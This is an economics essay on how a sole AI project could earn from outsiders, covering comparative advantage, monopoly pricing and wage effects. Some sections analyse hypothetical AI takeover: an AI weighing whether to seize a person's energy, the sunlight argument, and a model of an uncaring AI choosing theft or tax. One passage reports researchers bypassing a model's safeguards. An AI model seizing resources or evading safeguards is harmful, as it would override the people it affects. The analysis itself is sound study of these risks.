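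The Omegas use this hardware only to improve Prometheus and sell none of it. They sell batteries, solar panels, drugs and simple robots through companies whose owners nobody can trace. Like OpenBrain, they keep whatever would most help a competitor and trade the rest for labour and materials.

The story is fiction, so its revenue figures are not evidence. Its first step would probably fail today. Binder notes that AI already does jobs like transcription and routine translation far more cheaply than people do. Outsiders with ordinary AI would therefore pay a new supplier very little for such work. A project would need to sell work that existing AI couldn't do.

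### Models that companies withheld in 2026

AI companies have already held back some of their best systems, mainly for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not release it generally, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered it to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that look after important software. The partners included Google, which builds competing models, so Anthropic was evidently not trying to keep Mythos from its rivals.

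Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It came out on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking, while Mythos has fewer and at first went only to trusted partners. Anthropic still used this arrangement in November, when organisations working on security or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. So a company can sell a second-best product by blocking some uses of its best model instead of building a weaker one.

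The price also fell by about two-thirds in seven months. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives $8 and $40 for the newer models. Cheaper computing and competition from other laboratories could both explain the fall. A project with no rivals would have less reason to pass lower costs on to its customers.

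A government can also decide what gets sold. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the Commerce Department issued the order, which was the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

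Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it complied and trained a new filter to block the technique. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

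A German factory that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access late on a Friday evening and had to use an older model for almost three weeks, though it would have kept any robots it had already built. A buyer of cognitive work therefore depends on the seller's government as well as the seller, and a project that relied on foreign sales could lose its income just as suddenly.

By November the gap between what the laboratories had and what they sold seemed to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. The companies could still sell products in science, mathematics and business without giving customers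 access to the models. In practice this would look a lot like Kokotajlo's plan, although the people proposing it are worried about safety. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which gave outsiders the proof without access to the model.

In the one clear case so far, a withheld model reached the public in less than three months, while several laboratories were competing for customers. That is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had no competitors and could wait for years.

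### How much outsiders could pay

Outsiders can pay only with what they produce or own. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows the project's yearly revenue if outsiders spent various shares of that amount on its products. It also shows how long that revenue would take to add up to $400 trillion, Forethought's rough estimate of the value of all the world's physical capital. The calculations leave out economic growth and price changes.

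| Share of world output | Revenue per year | Time to add up to $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (the Omega Team after three months) | $37 billion | about 11,000 years |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 333 years |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 67 years |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 33 years |
| 25% | $30 trillion | 13 years |

The last row is almost certainly out of reach. The world puts about a quarter of its output into new buildings and equipment, so a project that spent $30 trillion a year on them would leave nothing for anyone else, even to replace what had worn out. People also have to pay for food and rent before they can buy anything from the project.

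Outsiders could pay more for a while by borrowing or by selling land and shares. That would change who owned the existing factories without adding any new ones. If a government printed money to pay the project, that would not increase the number of lathes the project could buy.

The limit would rise if the project's products made outsiders more productive. The German factory's owners could afford to pay several times their old earnings for the AI because they paid out of the income it created. A project that sold only films could take money that people now spend on other things, but total output would stay about the same. To earn much more, it would have to sell the designs and cognitive work that teach outsiders the most.

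So the project couldn't buy the world's industry with its sales revenue. That revenue would pay for the first factories, which would then have to multiply. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the rest of the world, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling when AI first matches people, but later thought it more plausible for the more advanced AI that might follow an intelligence explosion.

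If the money doubled every year, which is closer to the estimates for ordinary technology, $1 trillion would take 8.6 years to become $400 trillion. Starting with $12 trillion would cut that to about five years. Selling twelve times as much would save the project about three and a half years. That could decide the outcome if its monopoly lasted six years, but not if it lasted only one.

### Why physical goods would get dearer first

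AI may eventually make goods cheap, but Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise first, because building new factories would increase demand before the factories could increase supply.

Suppose the makers of machine tools can deliver 100,000 of them this year at €100,000 each, and can't make more until they expand. The project orders 20,000. That leaves 80,000 for other customers, so the price rises until they want only that many. If they cut their orders by about 5% for every 10% rise in the price, it has to rise by about 56%. The project then pays €3.1 billion for machines that would have cost €2 billion at the old price. The other customers pay €12.5 billion for 80,000 machines, when all 100,000 would have cost them €10 billion. The makers receive about €15.6 billion instead of €10 billion for the same output.

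The outsiders who would gain are those who already own what the project needs or can do the work it needs. They include machine-tool makers, electricians, builders, mining companies and anyone with a power station or a spare factory, perhaps even a disused workshop. Binder expects idle plants to start up again and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

Everyone else who needed the machinery, materials and workers the project was buying would lose. A bakery would pay more for a new oven, and a family more for roof repairs. A hospital might have to postpone a new wing because the builders had gone to work on a robot factory. Poor countries that import their machinery could do especially badly if they had little the project wanted to buy.

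Cognitive work would get cheaper at the same time. A building firm might gain from both higher prices for its work and cheaper design and legal advice. An architect who wanted to build a house could earn less from selling plans and pay more for construction.

The price rise would also hurt the project, since each euro of revenue would buy fewer machines. The project could spread its orders over time or help its suppliers expand, and waiting would do it little harm if it expected to stay ahead for many years. If it expected a rival within months, it would probably pay whatever the machines cost, and the owners of scarce equipment would make large profits.

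### What outsiders could offer after self-sufficiency

Once machines can do all the work, the project would need to buy far fewer things from outsiders, but it would still need land to build on and minerals to mine.

Land is the clearest example of something the project would need from outsiders, because it can't be manufactured. As long as the project respects property, it has to buy or rent sites for its mines, solar panels and factories. But it could choose among sites in many countries, so a landowner who asked too much would lose the sale. Rich mineral deposits are harder to replace, so the owner of a good copper mine could charge a lot before the project switched to extracting copper from ordinary rock or using aluminium instead. Those prices would hold only until the project found something cheaper, perhaps in space.

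People might also sell their time to the project's owners. Binder mentions singing and babysitting as jobs that we may want people to keep doing. A machine could copy a painting exactly, but some buyers would still want the one a person made. But there might be very few buyers. If the project had 5,000 owners and each employed 200 people, that would be a million jobs in a world with more than three billion workers. A project owned by all the citizens of a large country would need far more workers.

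Outsiders could also sell legal recognition. Their courts decide who owns a mine, and their governments decide whether a ship may dock or a drug may go on sale. Recognition costs them almost nothing to give, and machines can't produce it. The project might also pay governments and the public for their consent, so that they don't obstruct it with sanctions, sabotage or war. It would pay as much as their resistance would otherwise cost it. Recognition and consent would be worth a great deal to a project that stayed within the law or feared attack, but very little to one that could safely ignore everyone.

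Many things the project could make for itself might still be cheaper to buy, if its machines could be used to make something more valuable. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it could leave outsiders with more to sell than this list suggests.

Outsiders could still use money to buy houses, haircuts and factory goods from each other. Whether the project would sell them anything depends on what it could do with their money. Davidson argues that people with enough dollars could buy AI and new physical technology, and so share in the growth. Kokotajlo doubts this, because the company that owned the technology wouldn't have to sell to potential rivals.

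A project that wanted to buy land or mining rights, or hire singers, would still accept money. It would also need money for taxes, if a government could make it pay them. But once it had all the money it could use, it would have no reason to sell robots for more. A supplier who sold it parts in the early years and saved the cash to buy robots later might find none for sale. A supplier paid in robots, or in shares of the project, would own part of what the parts had helped to build.

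## Whether trade continues when one side is better at everything

A project whose machines did every job better than people might still buy human work because of comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Ricardo's arithmetic is sound, but it may not apply to trade between people and very advanced machines.

### Ricardo's wine and cloth

Ricardo imagined that Portugal needed fewer workers than England to make either wine or cloth, and found that both countries would still gain from trade. *Studies in the Theory of International Trade* (Viner, 1937) gives Ricardo's figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

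| Country | Workers per unit of cloth | Workers per unit of wine | Wine given up per unit of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 100/120 = 5/6 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 90/80 = 9/8 |

If England moves 100 workers from wine to cloth, it gains a unit of cloth and loses five-sixths of a unit of wine. Portugal would lose more wine to gain the same amount of cloth. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, even though Portugal makes cloth with fewer workers.

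Both countries gain at any price between 5/6 and 9/8 of a unit of wine per unit of cloth. Below that range England would rather make its own wine, and above it Portugal would rather make its own cloth. At Ricardo's price of one for one, England gets its wine for the work of 100 people instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90.

Both sides gain only because the two ratios differ. If Portugal needed exactly half as many workers as England for both goods, the ratios would match and no price would benefit both countries. Similarly, a project that was a thousand times better than people at everything would gain nothing by trading with them, but one that was a thousand times better at design and only ten times better at plumbing could gain by hiring plumbers.

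### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online post, applies the same arithmetic to a person and an AI. The person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

With the energy it takes to make one video, the person could make one hamburger and the AI could make four, so both gain from trading at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. At two hamburgers per video, the person uses 10,000 joules to make a video and trades it for two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

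So the AI gains 10 joules from the trade. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Even if it bargained the person down to the lowest price they would accept, it would save only 15 joules per video.

The post calculates that if the person had enough energy for 100 videos and the world would last only one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That threshold seems too low. If a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would be risking a guaranteed 1,000 joules for a chance at a million, so it would need a better than one in 1,000 chance of success. If failure also brought a fine of a million joules, it would need slightly better than even odds. The fine affects the decision far more than the gains from trade do.

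### A comparative advantage can pay very little

In the example, the person owns the energy. Suppose they have to buy it with their earnings instead. The AI will never pay more than 20 joules for a video, because it can make one itself for that much, but the person uses 10,000 joules to make one. The person still has a comparative advantage in videos but can't earn enough from making them to live.

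Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point about wages in general, that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy enough food. A reader of *What about the horses*, an essay arguing that people will keep valuable work, describes the human body's need for about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day, as a minimum wage set by biology. If each video sold for 20 joules, a person would have to sell 432,000 a day to stay alive.

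Wages can also fall a long way without anyone losing a job. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a limited form of human-level AI cuts specialists' wages by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, while employment stays the same. Wages fall because the AI makes skills less scarce, and part of what people earned came from that scarcity.

### Whether computing power would stay scarce

The best-known case for optimism is Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith, an economics blogger, accepts that AI may become better than people at every job but argues that people could still have well-paid work, because there will never be enough computing power to do everything.

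In Smith's example, a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as the doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. Smith adds that in a very rich society, patients might happily pay $2,000 for the human doctor's appointment.

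This depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as the supply of computing power, but AI and people both need energy and land. Smith accepts that if AI's owners could easily turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith clarifies that good jobs are possible rather than certain, and supports some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

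Smith hopes that chips will stay hard to make, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. They may stay hard to make for today's chipmakers, but if a project's machines could build chip factories, its computing power would depend mostly on how much energy, land and material it could get.

In the hamburger example, the share of its energy that the AI saves by trading shrinks as the project's capacity grows. Suppose the AI wants equal numbers of hamburgers and videos, and the person can make 100 videos a day. With a million joules a day, the AI can have about 40,000 of each, so it makes nearly all the videos itself. The person's 100 videos save it at most 2,000 joules, or 0.2% of its energy. If the AI had a thousand times as much energy, the same 100 videos would save it at most 0.0002%.

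But the price need not collapse if several AIs compete for the person's videos, because they would bid it up to four hamburgers, which is what it costs them to make a video themselves. According to Viner, the economists Nicholson and Graham noticed the same thing about countries. A large country trading with a small one often has to keep making both goods, so its own costs set the price and the small country gets nearly all the gain. The person would get the best price in the range, but it would stay at four hamburgers however rich the AIs became. A project that was the only buyer could pay much less.

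Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a whole economy in which computers can do any job and computing power grows without limit. People can't simply keep the jobs in which they have a comparative advantage, because if a job is essential to growth, a fixed number of workers will eventually be too few and computers will have to do it as well. Some inessential work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with people. In either case, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

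Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can do about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the world's current computing power. If computing power grew tenfold a year, it would catch up in five to seven years. AI could replace people sooner, because it may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

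A share near zero can still be a decent income if the total is enormous. Smith thinks the value of AI's time would keep rising as society got richer, and would pull wages up with it. In Restrepo's basic model, that value levels off. In a second version, computers also do research, which makes each unit of computing more productive. The equations then imply that wages rise too, though more slowly than output.

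Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up with less than they earned before. A representative group of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy has to pay them at least that much. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production in the zone also needs land and energy, the workers have to own these already or outbid the project for them.

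### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how new technology even helped them for a long time. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, and there was still plenty of work for horses. Railways ruined competing coaches, cutting the number running daily between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years. But horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then petrol engines became able to do practically every job a horse could do, and by 1960 the United States had 85% fewer horses.

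The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't save horses. A farmer has a horse, a tractor and three acres to plough each day. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and the tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

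If the tractor ploughs all three acres, it has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of them, the tractor can haul 30, so the horse is worth 10 ton-miles a day. If the farmer earns 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse brings in a dollar a day. If its feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer will get rid of it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors replaced horses, but the other costs of keeping a horse fell less.

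Defenders of human work point to several differences between people and horses. According to *What about the horses*, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, while AI will be much further ahead of people in some jobs than in others. But the horse in the example loses its job even though the tractor's advantage also varies, from five times better at ploughing to ten times better at hauling. A better explanation, suggested by a reader of the essay, is that factories could make as many engines as anyone wanted. The reader estimates that raising and training a new worker takes about 20 years and costs about $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes 20 minutes.

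The essay also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new tools and will own the AI. Better tools would help outsiders if the project sold to them. Ownership wouldn't help, because by definition outsiders own none of the project.

*You are not a horse* (2026) argues that human labour can't become worthless as long as people still buy anything with human work in it. If AI took over 85% of the economy, and human labour made up 30% of the cost of the remaining 15%, workers would still receive 4.5% of all spending. Workers' income would collapse completely only under much more extreme conditions. But the 15% is an assumption, and the true figure could be far lower if the project itself did most of the spending, on mines and machines.

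Perhaps the most important difference is that horses never owned their pasture, whereas outsiders own farms, houses and power stations. As long as they keep this property, they can feed and employ one another even if the project buys nothing from them. A tenant with no land is more like the horse, because the project might offer the landlord more for the land.

### Explaining the work and checking it

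People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops or clearing crumbs from a cafeteria floor. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for about $5 in sugar. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or make a deal with them, an obstacle that wouldn't exist between us and AI because AI can talk to us.

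This answers the claim that the strong never trade with the weak, but it doesn't show that people would have anything to offer. Grace notes that ants can do many things we can't, while machines may eventually do everything that people do. But even someone with no useful skills can agree to get out of the way. If ants would leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off than if we killed them. A project might pay people to move from a site it wanted, if that cost less than forcing them out.

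Even when communication is possible, it takes time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that an AI might finish a job before anyone could explain it to a person. This probably wouldn't matter much while the project was short of robots. In the German factory described earlier, the AI can instruct 500 workers through headsets, using a moment of computing time to get hours of skilled manual work that it can't yet get elsewhere. Once a robot could do the work without instructions, even a short conversation might take more computing time than the worker's help was worth.

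People might also lose work they were relatively good at because machines did the steps before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that, depending on the neighbouring steps, the cheapest arrangement can give a step to AI however large a person's advantage at it. For example, a translator might be relatively good at choosing a book's title, but sending them the manuscript for that one decision could cost more than it saved.

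Poor-quality work is a more serious problem, because it can make even free labour too expensive. Suppose a machinist drills holes in metal castings that cost €1,000 each and spoils 5% of them, while a robot spoils 1%. On average, the machinist wastes €40 more per casting than the robot. If the robot's time costs €30 per casting, the factory would do better to use the robot even if the machinist worked for free. The reply to Smith gives surgery and driving as other jobs where mistakes do serious damage. People would do better in work that uses few valuable materials and where mistakes do little damage.

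They would also have to keep changing jobs. If the AI in the hamburger example learned to make videos for 2 joules instead of 20, it would give up less than half a hamburger for each video. The person should then switch from making videos to making hamburgers. Switching is easy in an example with two goods, but a doctor who has trained for ten years could have to start again, perhaps just before the advantage shifted back.

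### Why the project might not just take what it wants

Ricardo's example leaves out the possibility that one country invades the other. A sufficiently powerful project could invade, and it would most want to take land and energy, which are valuable even if their owners are unproductive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, makes this argument with sunlight. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose only about 0.00000005% of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky argues that losing so little doesn't give the AI a reason to leave the gap. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a man that rich won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, or pay $77 for a biscuit he can get elsewhere for a few cents. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain by trading what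 they make, but it doesn't mean that people would make better use of the sunlight than the AI would.

The reply works against the claim that outsiders would be safe merely because the universe is large. It is weaker against a project run by people who care at least slightly about others, since even slight concern would be enough for them to accept the tiny cost of supporting outsiders. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence. He describes support for people who have no leverage as charity, and expects it to cost little compared with total wealth. How much outsiders received would depend on the owners' generosity, or on whoever could tax the owners.

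A selfish project might also have reasons to trade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that much of a country's value lies in its infrastructure and population, and that an invader would have to rebuild the infrastructure and win over the population. This is a strong reason for peace until the project is self-sufficient, because a chip factory is of little use without the people who know how to run it. After that, the project could demolish the factory and use the site.

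*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models how an AI that cares nothing for people would choose between trading and stealing. The reasoning also fits a selfish project. The project will trade as long as governments can punish theft and it expects them to. But governments will punish a theft only if punishing it would harm them less than letting it go, so the project could still commit many small thefts unpunished.

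Thompson argues that even if nobody can punish the project, it may hold back from theft because people produce less after being robbed. Suppose taking everything would bring in 100 this year (*S*) but only 20 in each later year (*s*), while a tax would bring in 60 every year (*T*). The project will choose the tax if it values income next year at least half as much as income now. In Thompson's notation, the condition is *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where *δ* is the value today of one unit of income next year. An AI that expected to exist for centuries would probably be patient enough to choose the tax.

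This assumes that the stolen resources produce less without their former owners. In the hamburger example they produce 500 times as much. If the project could seize land and earn 500 a year from it with its own machines, it would gain by stealing however much it valued the future, and would gain more the more it did so. Thompson's reasoning therefore doesn't cover people who hold land the project wants but whose work it doesn't need.

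Thompson also suggests that people could refuse to produce more than they need unless the project pays in advance, since nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. That could work for parts or songs, but not for land, which already exists.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they have more to gain from trade than from war. A company already has those rights. A project that depended on the courts to protect its factories would risk losing that protection if it robbed others, but this risk would deter it only while it needed the courts.

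Law can restrain even very powerful parties if no one of them can beat all the others. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why such parties might also protect much weaker people. Anyone who plans a robbery has to recruit a majority without being reported, and each recruit has to worry about being in the next minority to be robbed. If the project became stronger than everyone else combined, it wouldn't need recruits, and outsiders could no longer rely on this protection. Weapons such as nuclear missiles might keep it from becoming that strong.

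Even then, the project's owners, engineers and security staff would need some way to settle disputes with one another, and they already have property law. If they stopped honoring outsiders' property rights, a minority shareholder might reasonably fear being next. The economist Robin Hanson expects something similar with advanced robots. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing life among them to retiring abroad, where you have few skills to sell and mainly want the locals to respect your savings. If the locals use the same law among themselves, those savings could last a long time.

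How safe other people's property is depends partly on how clearly the project can tell its own members from outsiders. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clean dividing line makes it easier to rob one side without frightening the other. The line between the project's owners and everyone else would be very clear. It would be less clear if pension funds, suppliers and foreign governments held shares in the project, because taking their property would then mean taking from some of its owners.

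## How a sole seller and its customers divide the gains

If the project trades with outsiders instead of taking what it wants, prices determine how much each side gains. The project can charge a lot because it has no competitors, but it may not know how much each customer would pay, and some of its own suppliers have no competitors either. Economic models can show how these factors affect the split. The evidence on the share of gains that innovators and AI companies have kept comes mostly from competitive markets, so it probably understates what a sole seller could take.

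### One price for everyone

The German factory was a single customer. Now suppose the project sells AI by the unit to many customers who value it differently. Demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price in euros and *Q* is the number of units sold. The customer who values a unit most would pay almost €100 for it, and at a price of €60 the project could sell 40 units. Each unit costs €20 to supply.

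If several sellers had the same AI, competition would push the price down to €20. Customers would buy 80 units and gain €40 a unit on average, or €3,200 in all.

A sole seller that charges everyone the same price makes a profit of (*P* − 20) × *Q* = (80 − *Q*) × *Q*. Its profit is highest, at €1,600, when it sells 40 units at €60 each. To sell a 41st unit, it would have to cut the price to €59, gaining €39 on the new unit but losing €40 on the others. Customers gain €800. Another €800 of potential gains is lost because the project doesn't supply 40 more units that customers value at more than the cost of supplying them.

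The seller can recover some of that loss by charging different customers different prices. The table is based on the assumptions that the seller can sort customers into groups by how much they value the AI, that it sets the most profitable price for each group, and that customers can't resell.

| Pricing | Units sold | Seller's profit | Customers' gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | €0 | €3,200 | €0 |
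| One monopoly price | 40 | €1,600 | €800 | €800 |
| Two prices | 53 | €2,133 | €711 | €356 |
| Four prices | 64 | €2,560 | €512 | €128 |
| Ten prices | 73 | €2,909 | €264 | €26 |
| A price for each customer | 80 | €3,200 | €0 | €0 |

In the last row the seller takes the whole €3,200 surplus. Customers get as much AI as they would under competition, but they are no better off than if it didn't exist. The seller could take most of the surplus without knowing exactly how much each customer would pay, since four prices already give it 80%.

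### Charging each customer as much as possible

Economists call the case in the last row first-degree price discrimination. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) treats it as a theoretical benchmark, because even sellers with a lot of data are unlikely to know exactly what each buyer would pay. Online sellers usually charge different prices to different groups, which takes less information and approaches the benchmark as the groups get smaller.

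The project would have better information than most sellers. Its AI would need access to data on the machines, orders and costs to run the German factory, so the project would know roughly how much the AI was adding to the owners' earnings. The project would know much less about a family buying one robot.

The project could also learn what customers would pay by haggling with them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested language models as buyers and sellers. The best sellers opened with prices far above their costs and lowered them gradually over several rounds, yet closed nearly all the possible deals. Buyers who resisted paid less, while those who made quick concessions revealed how much they were willing to pay. Strong models took about the same share of the surplus whether the item cost $20 or $2,000. A factory owner with lawyers and an ordinary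 AI would be harder to exploit than a simulated buyer, but the project's negotiator would also be much better than today's models.

A joining fee can achieve the same result without haggling. If one large firm accounted for all the demand in the example, the project could sell it AI at cost, €20 a unit, and charge up to €3,200 for access. At that price per unit, the firm would use all 80 units, and the project would collect the gain through the fee. With many different customers, the project would have to adjust the fee for each one.

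Resale would limit all these methods. If one customer can buy a robot for €30,000 and another would pay €60,000, the first can buy two and sell one to the second. The project could prevent resale more easily for AI that runs on its own computers than for robots or designs.

If the project took all the gains, it could also discourage customers from investing. Suppose the factory's owners could spend €5 million on changes that would make the AI worth €20 million more to them. If they expected the project to raise its price by the full €20 million, they wouldn't make the changes. A project that wanted its customers to grow would have to promise them part of the gain and convince them that it would keep the promise.

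So when selling AI services to large firms, the project could probably come much closer to perfect pricing than today's sellers do. This would be harder for goods that customers could resell.

### How a country can lose by buying

In the example above, customers can't end up worse off, because none of them has to buy. But a country can lose even when each firm in it chooses to buy, because one firm's purchase can affect other people's wages. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows this with a model of a small country that imports all its AI.

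The country has two industries, and both sell only at home. In one, many firms make slightly different products and can adopt AI. Firms that adopt it no longer need unskilled workers. These workers move to the other industry, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so their wages fall. The AI seller charges firms a fee for access to the AI and a usage fee for each unit they produce, and both fees go abroad.

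The usage fee raises firms' running costs, which they pass on in their prices. The access fee reduces the number of firms. Suppose people spend €1,000 million a year on the industry's products and firms set prices 25% above their running costs. That leaves €200 million to cover fixed costs. If the only fixed cost is a domestic licence at €2 million per firm, the industry can support 100 firms. If the AI seller then charges each firm another €2 million for access, it can support only 50.

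If total spending stays the same, €100 million that used to go to households through the licence fees now goes abroad. Customers also have half as many products to choose from, which by the model's formula is as bad for them as a 19% price rise.

Athey and Scott Morton write that the displaced workers can suffer a "double harm". Suppose that before AI an unskilled worker earns €100 a day and the goods they buy cost €100. Cheap AI cuts their wage to €80 and the cost of the goods to €90, so they can afford 11% less than before. If a monopolist then raises its fees and the cost of the goods rises to €98, the worker, still earning €80, can afford 18% less than before AI.

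This differs from the usual account, in which workers replaced by a machine benefit when it becomes more expensive, because firms hire some of them back. In this model a firm either uses AI or doesn't, so a moderate price rise brings back no jobs. The second harm isn't certain, though, because higher fees also push some skilled workers into the other industry. If that industry needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, unskilled wages may rise.

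Firms still buy because each one considers only its own costs, not the wages that workers lose or the money that goes abroad. The monopolist typically raises its fees until AI is only slightly more profitable for firms than their old methods. So firms gain almost nothing, workers lose, and the monopolist takes the remaining gains.

The falling wages of displaced workers limit the fees, because they make the old method of production cheaper and firms will pay less to avoid it. In the example, suppose the old method costs €50 a unit at the lower wages and the AI does the whole job. With no access fee, a firm would pay a usage fee of up to €50 a unit. If access costs €2 million, it would pay at most €42 a unit, because its savings on running costs have to make up for the access fee.

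Because of this trade-off, capping one fee shifts profit to the other. If the government capped the usage fee at €30 a unit, and wages and spending didn't change, the AI seller could raise the access fee to as much as €13 million, which would leave room for only 13 firms. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both fees and should also help displaced workers become more productive elsewhere.

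The model shows how the losses could arise but doesn't estimate how large they would be in any real country. It also leaves out exports, which could add to the losses if AI lowers the world price of goods a country sells because its labour is cheap. The project might well spend the fees on the country's own machine tools and copper. Some owners and workers would then do well, but the country would still give up the machine tools and copper to pay for the AI.

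### Slower adoption and smaller gains

A high price might instead protect workers by slowing the spread of AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches this result with a model in which people build the AI. The model includes workers whom AI can replace, such as some programmers and customer service staff; engineers, who can either build AI or work in the rest of the economy; and people such as nurses, who neither build AI nor are replaced by it. The paper's monopoly analysis leaves out the last group.

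AI is a perfect substitute for the replaceable workers, so while firms use both, those workers earn what the AI costs. A sole seller makes less AI than competing sellers would and charges more for it, so the replaceable workers' wages fall less. It also hires fewer engineers, so engineers' wages rise less. The wage gap between the two groups is narrower than under competition, but total output is smaller.

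The next table shows the numbers for Jackson and Kanik's main example of monopoly, in which only engineers build AI. Before AI, the two groups are the same size and each earns 50, for a total output of 100. AI is worth using once its productivity exceeds 1.

| AI productivity | Market | Replaceable workers | Engineers | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Competition | 35 | 71 | 0 | 106 |
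| 2 | Monopoly | 42 | 60 | 3 | 105 |
| 9 | Competition | 17 | 150 | 0 | 167 |
| 9 | Monopoly | 27 | 93 | 29 | 149 |

At both levels of productivity, the monopolist makes about half as much AI as a competitive industry would, and about a quarter of the total gain disappears.

Monopoly profits could in principle fully compensate the replaceable workers, but only once productivity reaches about 5.9. At a productivity of 2, those workers have lost 8 and the profit is only 3. At 9, they have lost 23 and the profit is 29. Total profit starts small because it equals the profit per unit times the number of units, and both start from zero. At a productivity of 1.1, the workers have already lost about 1.2, while the profit is less than 0.1.

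Jackson and Kanik also find that if a government redistributes the gains, competition can leave every group of workers better off than monopoly, because there is more to share. This includes replaceable workers, even though their wages are higher under monopoly.

The two models reach different conclusions about whether expensive AI helps the people it replaces, mainly because Jackson and Kanik, unlike Athey and Scott Morton, let firms adopt it gradually. Gradual adoption is probably the more realistic assumption while a firm is still handing over a few tasks at a time. But once a factory has rebuilt its production line around robots, a higher price for AI is unlikely to bring its old workers back.

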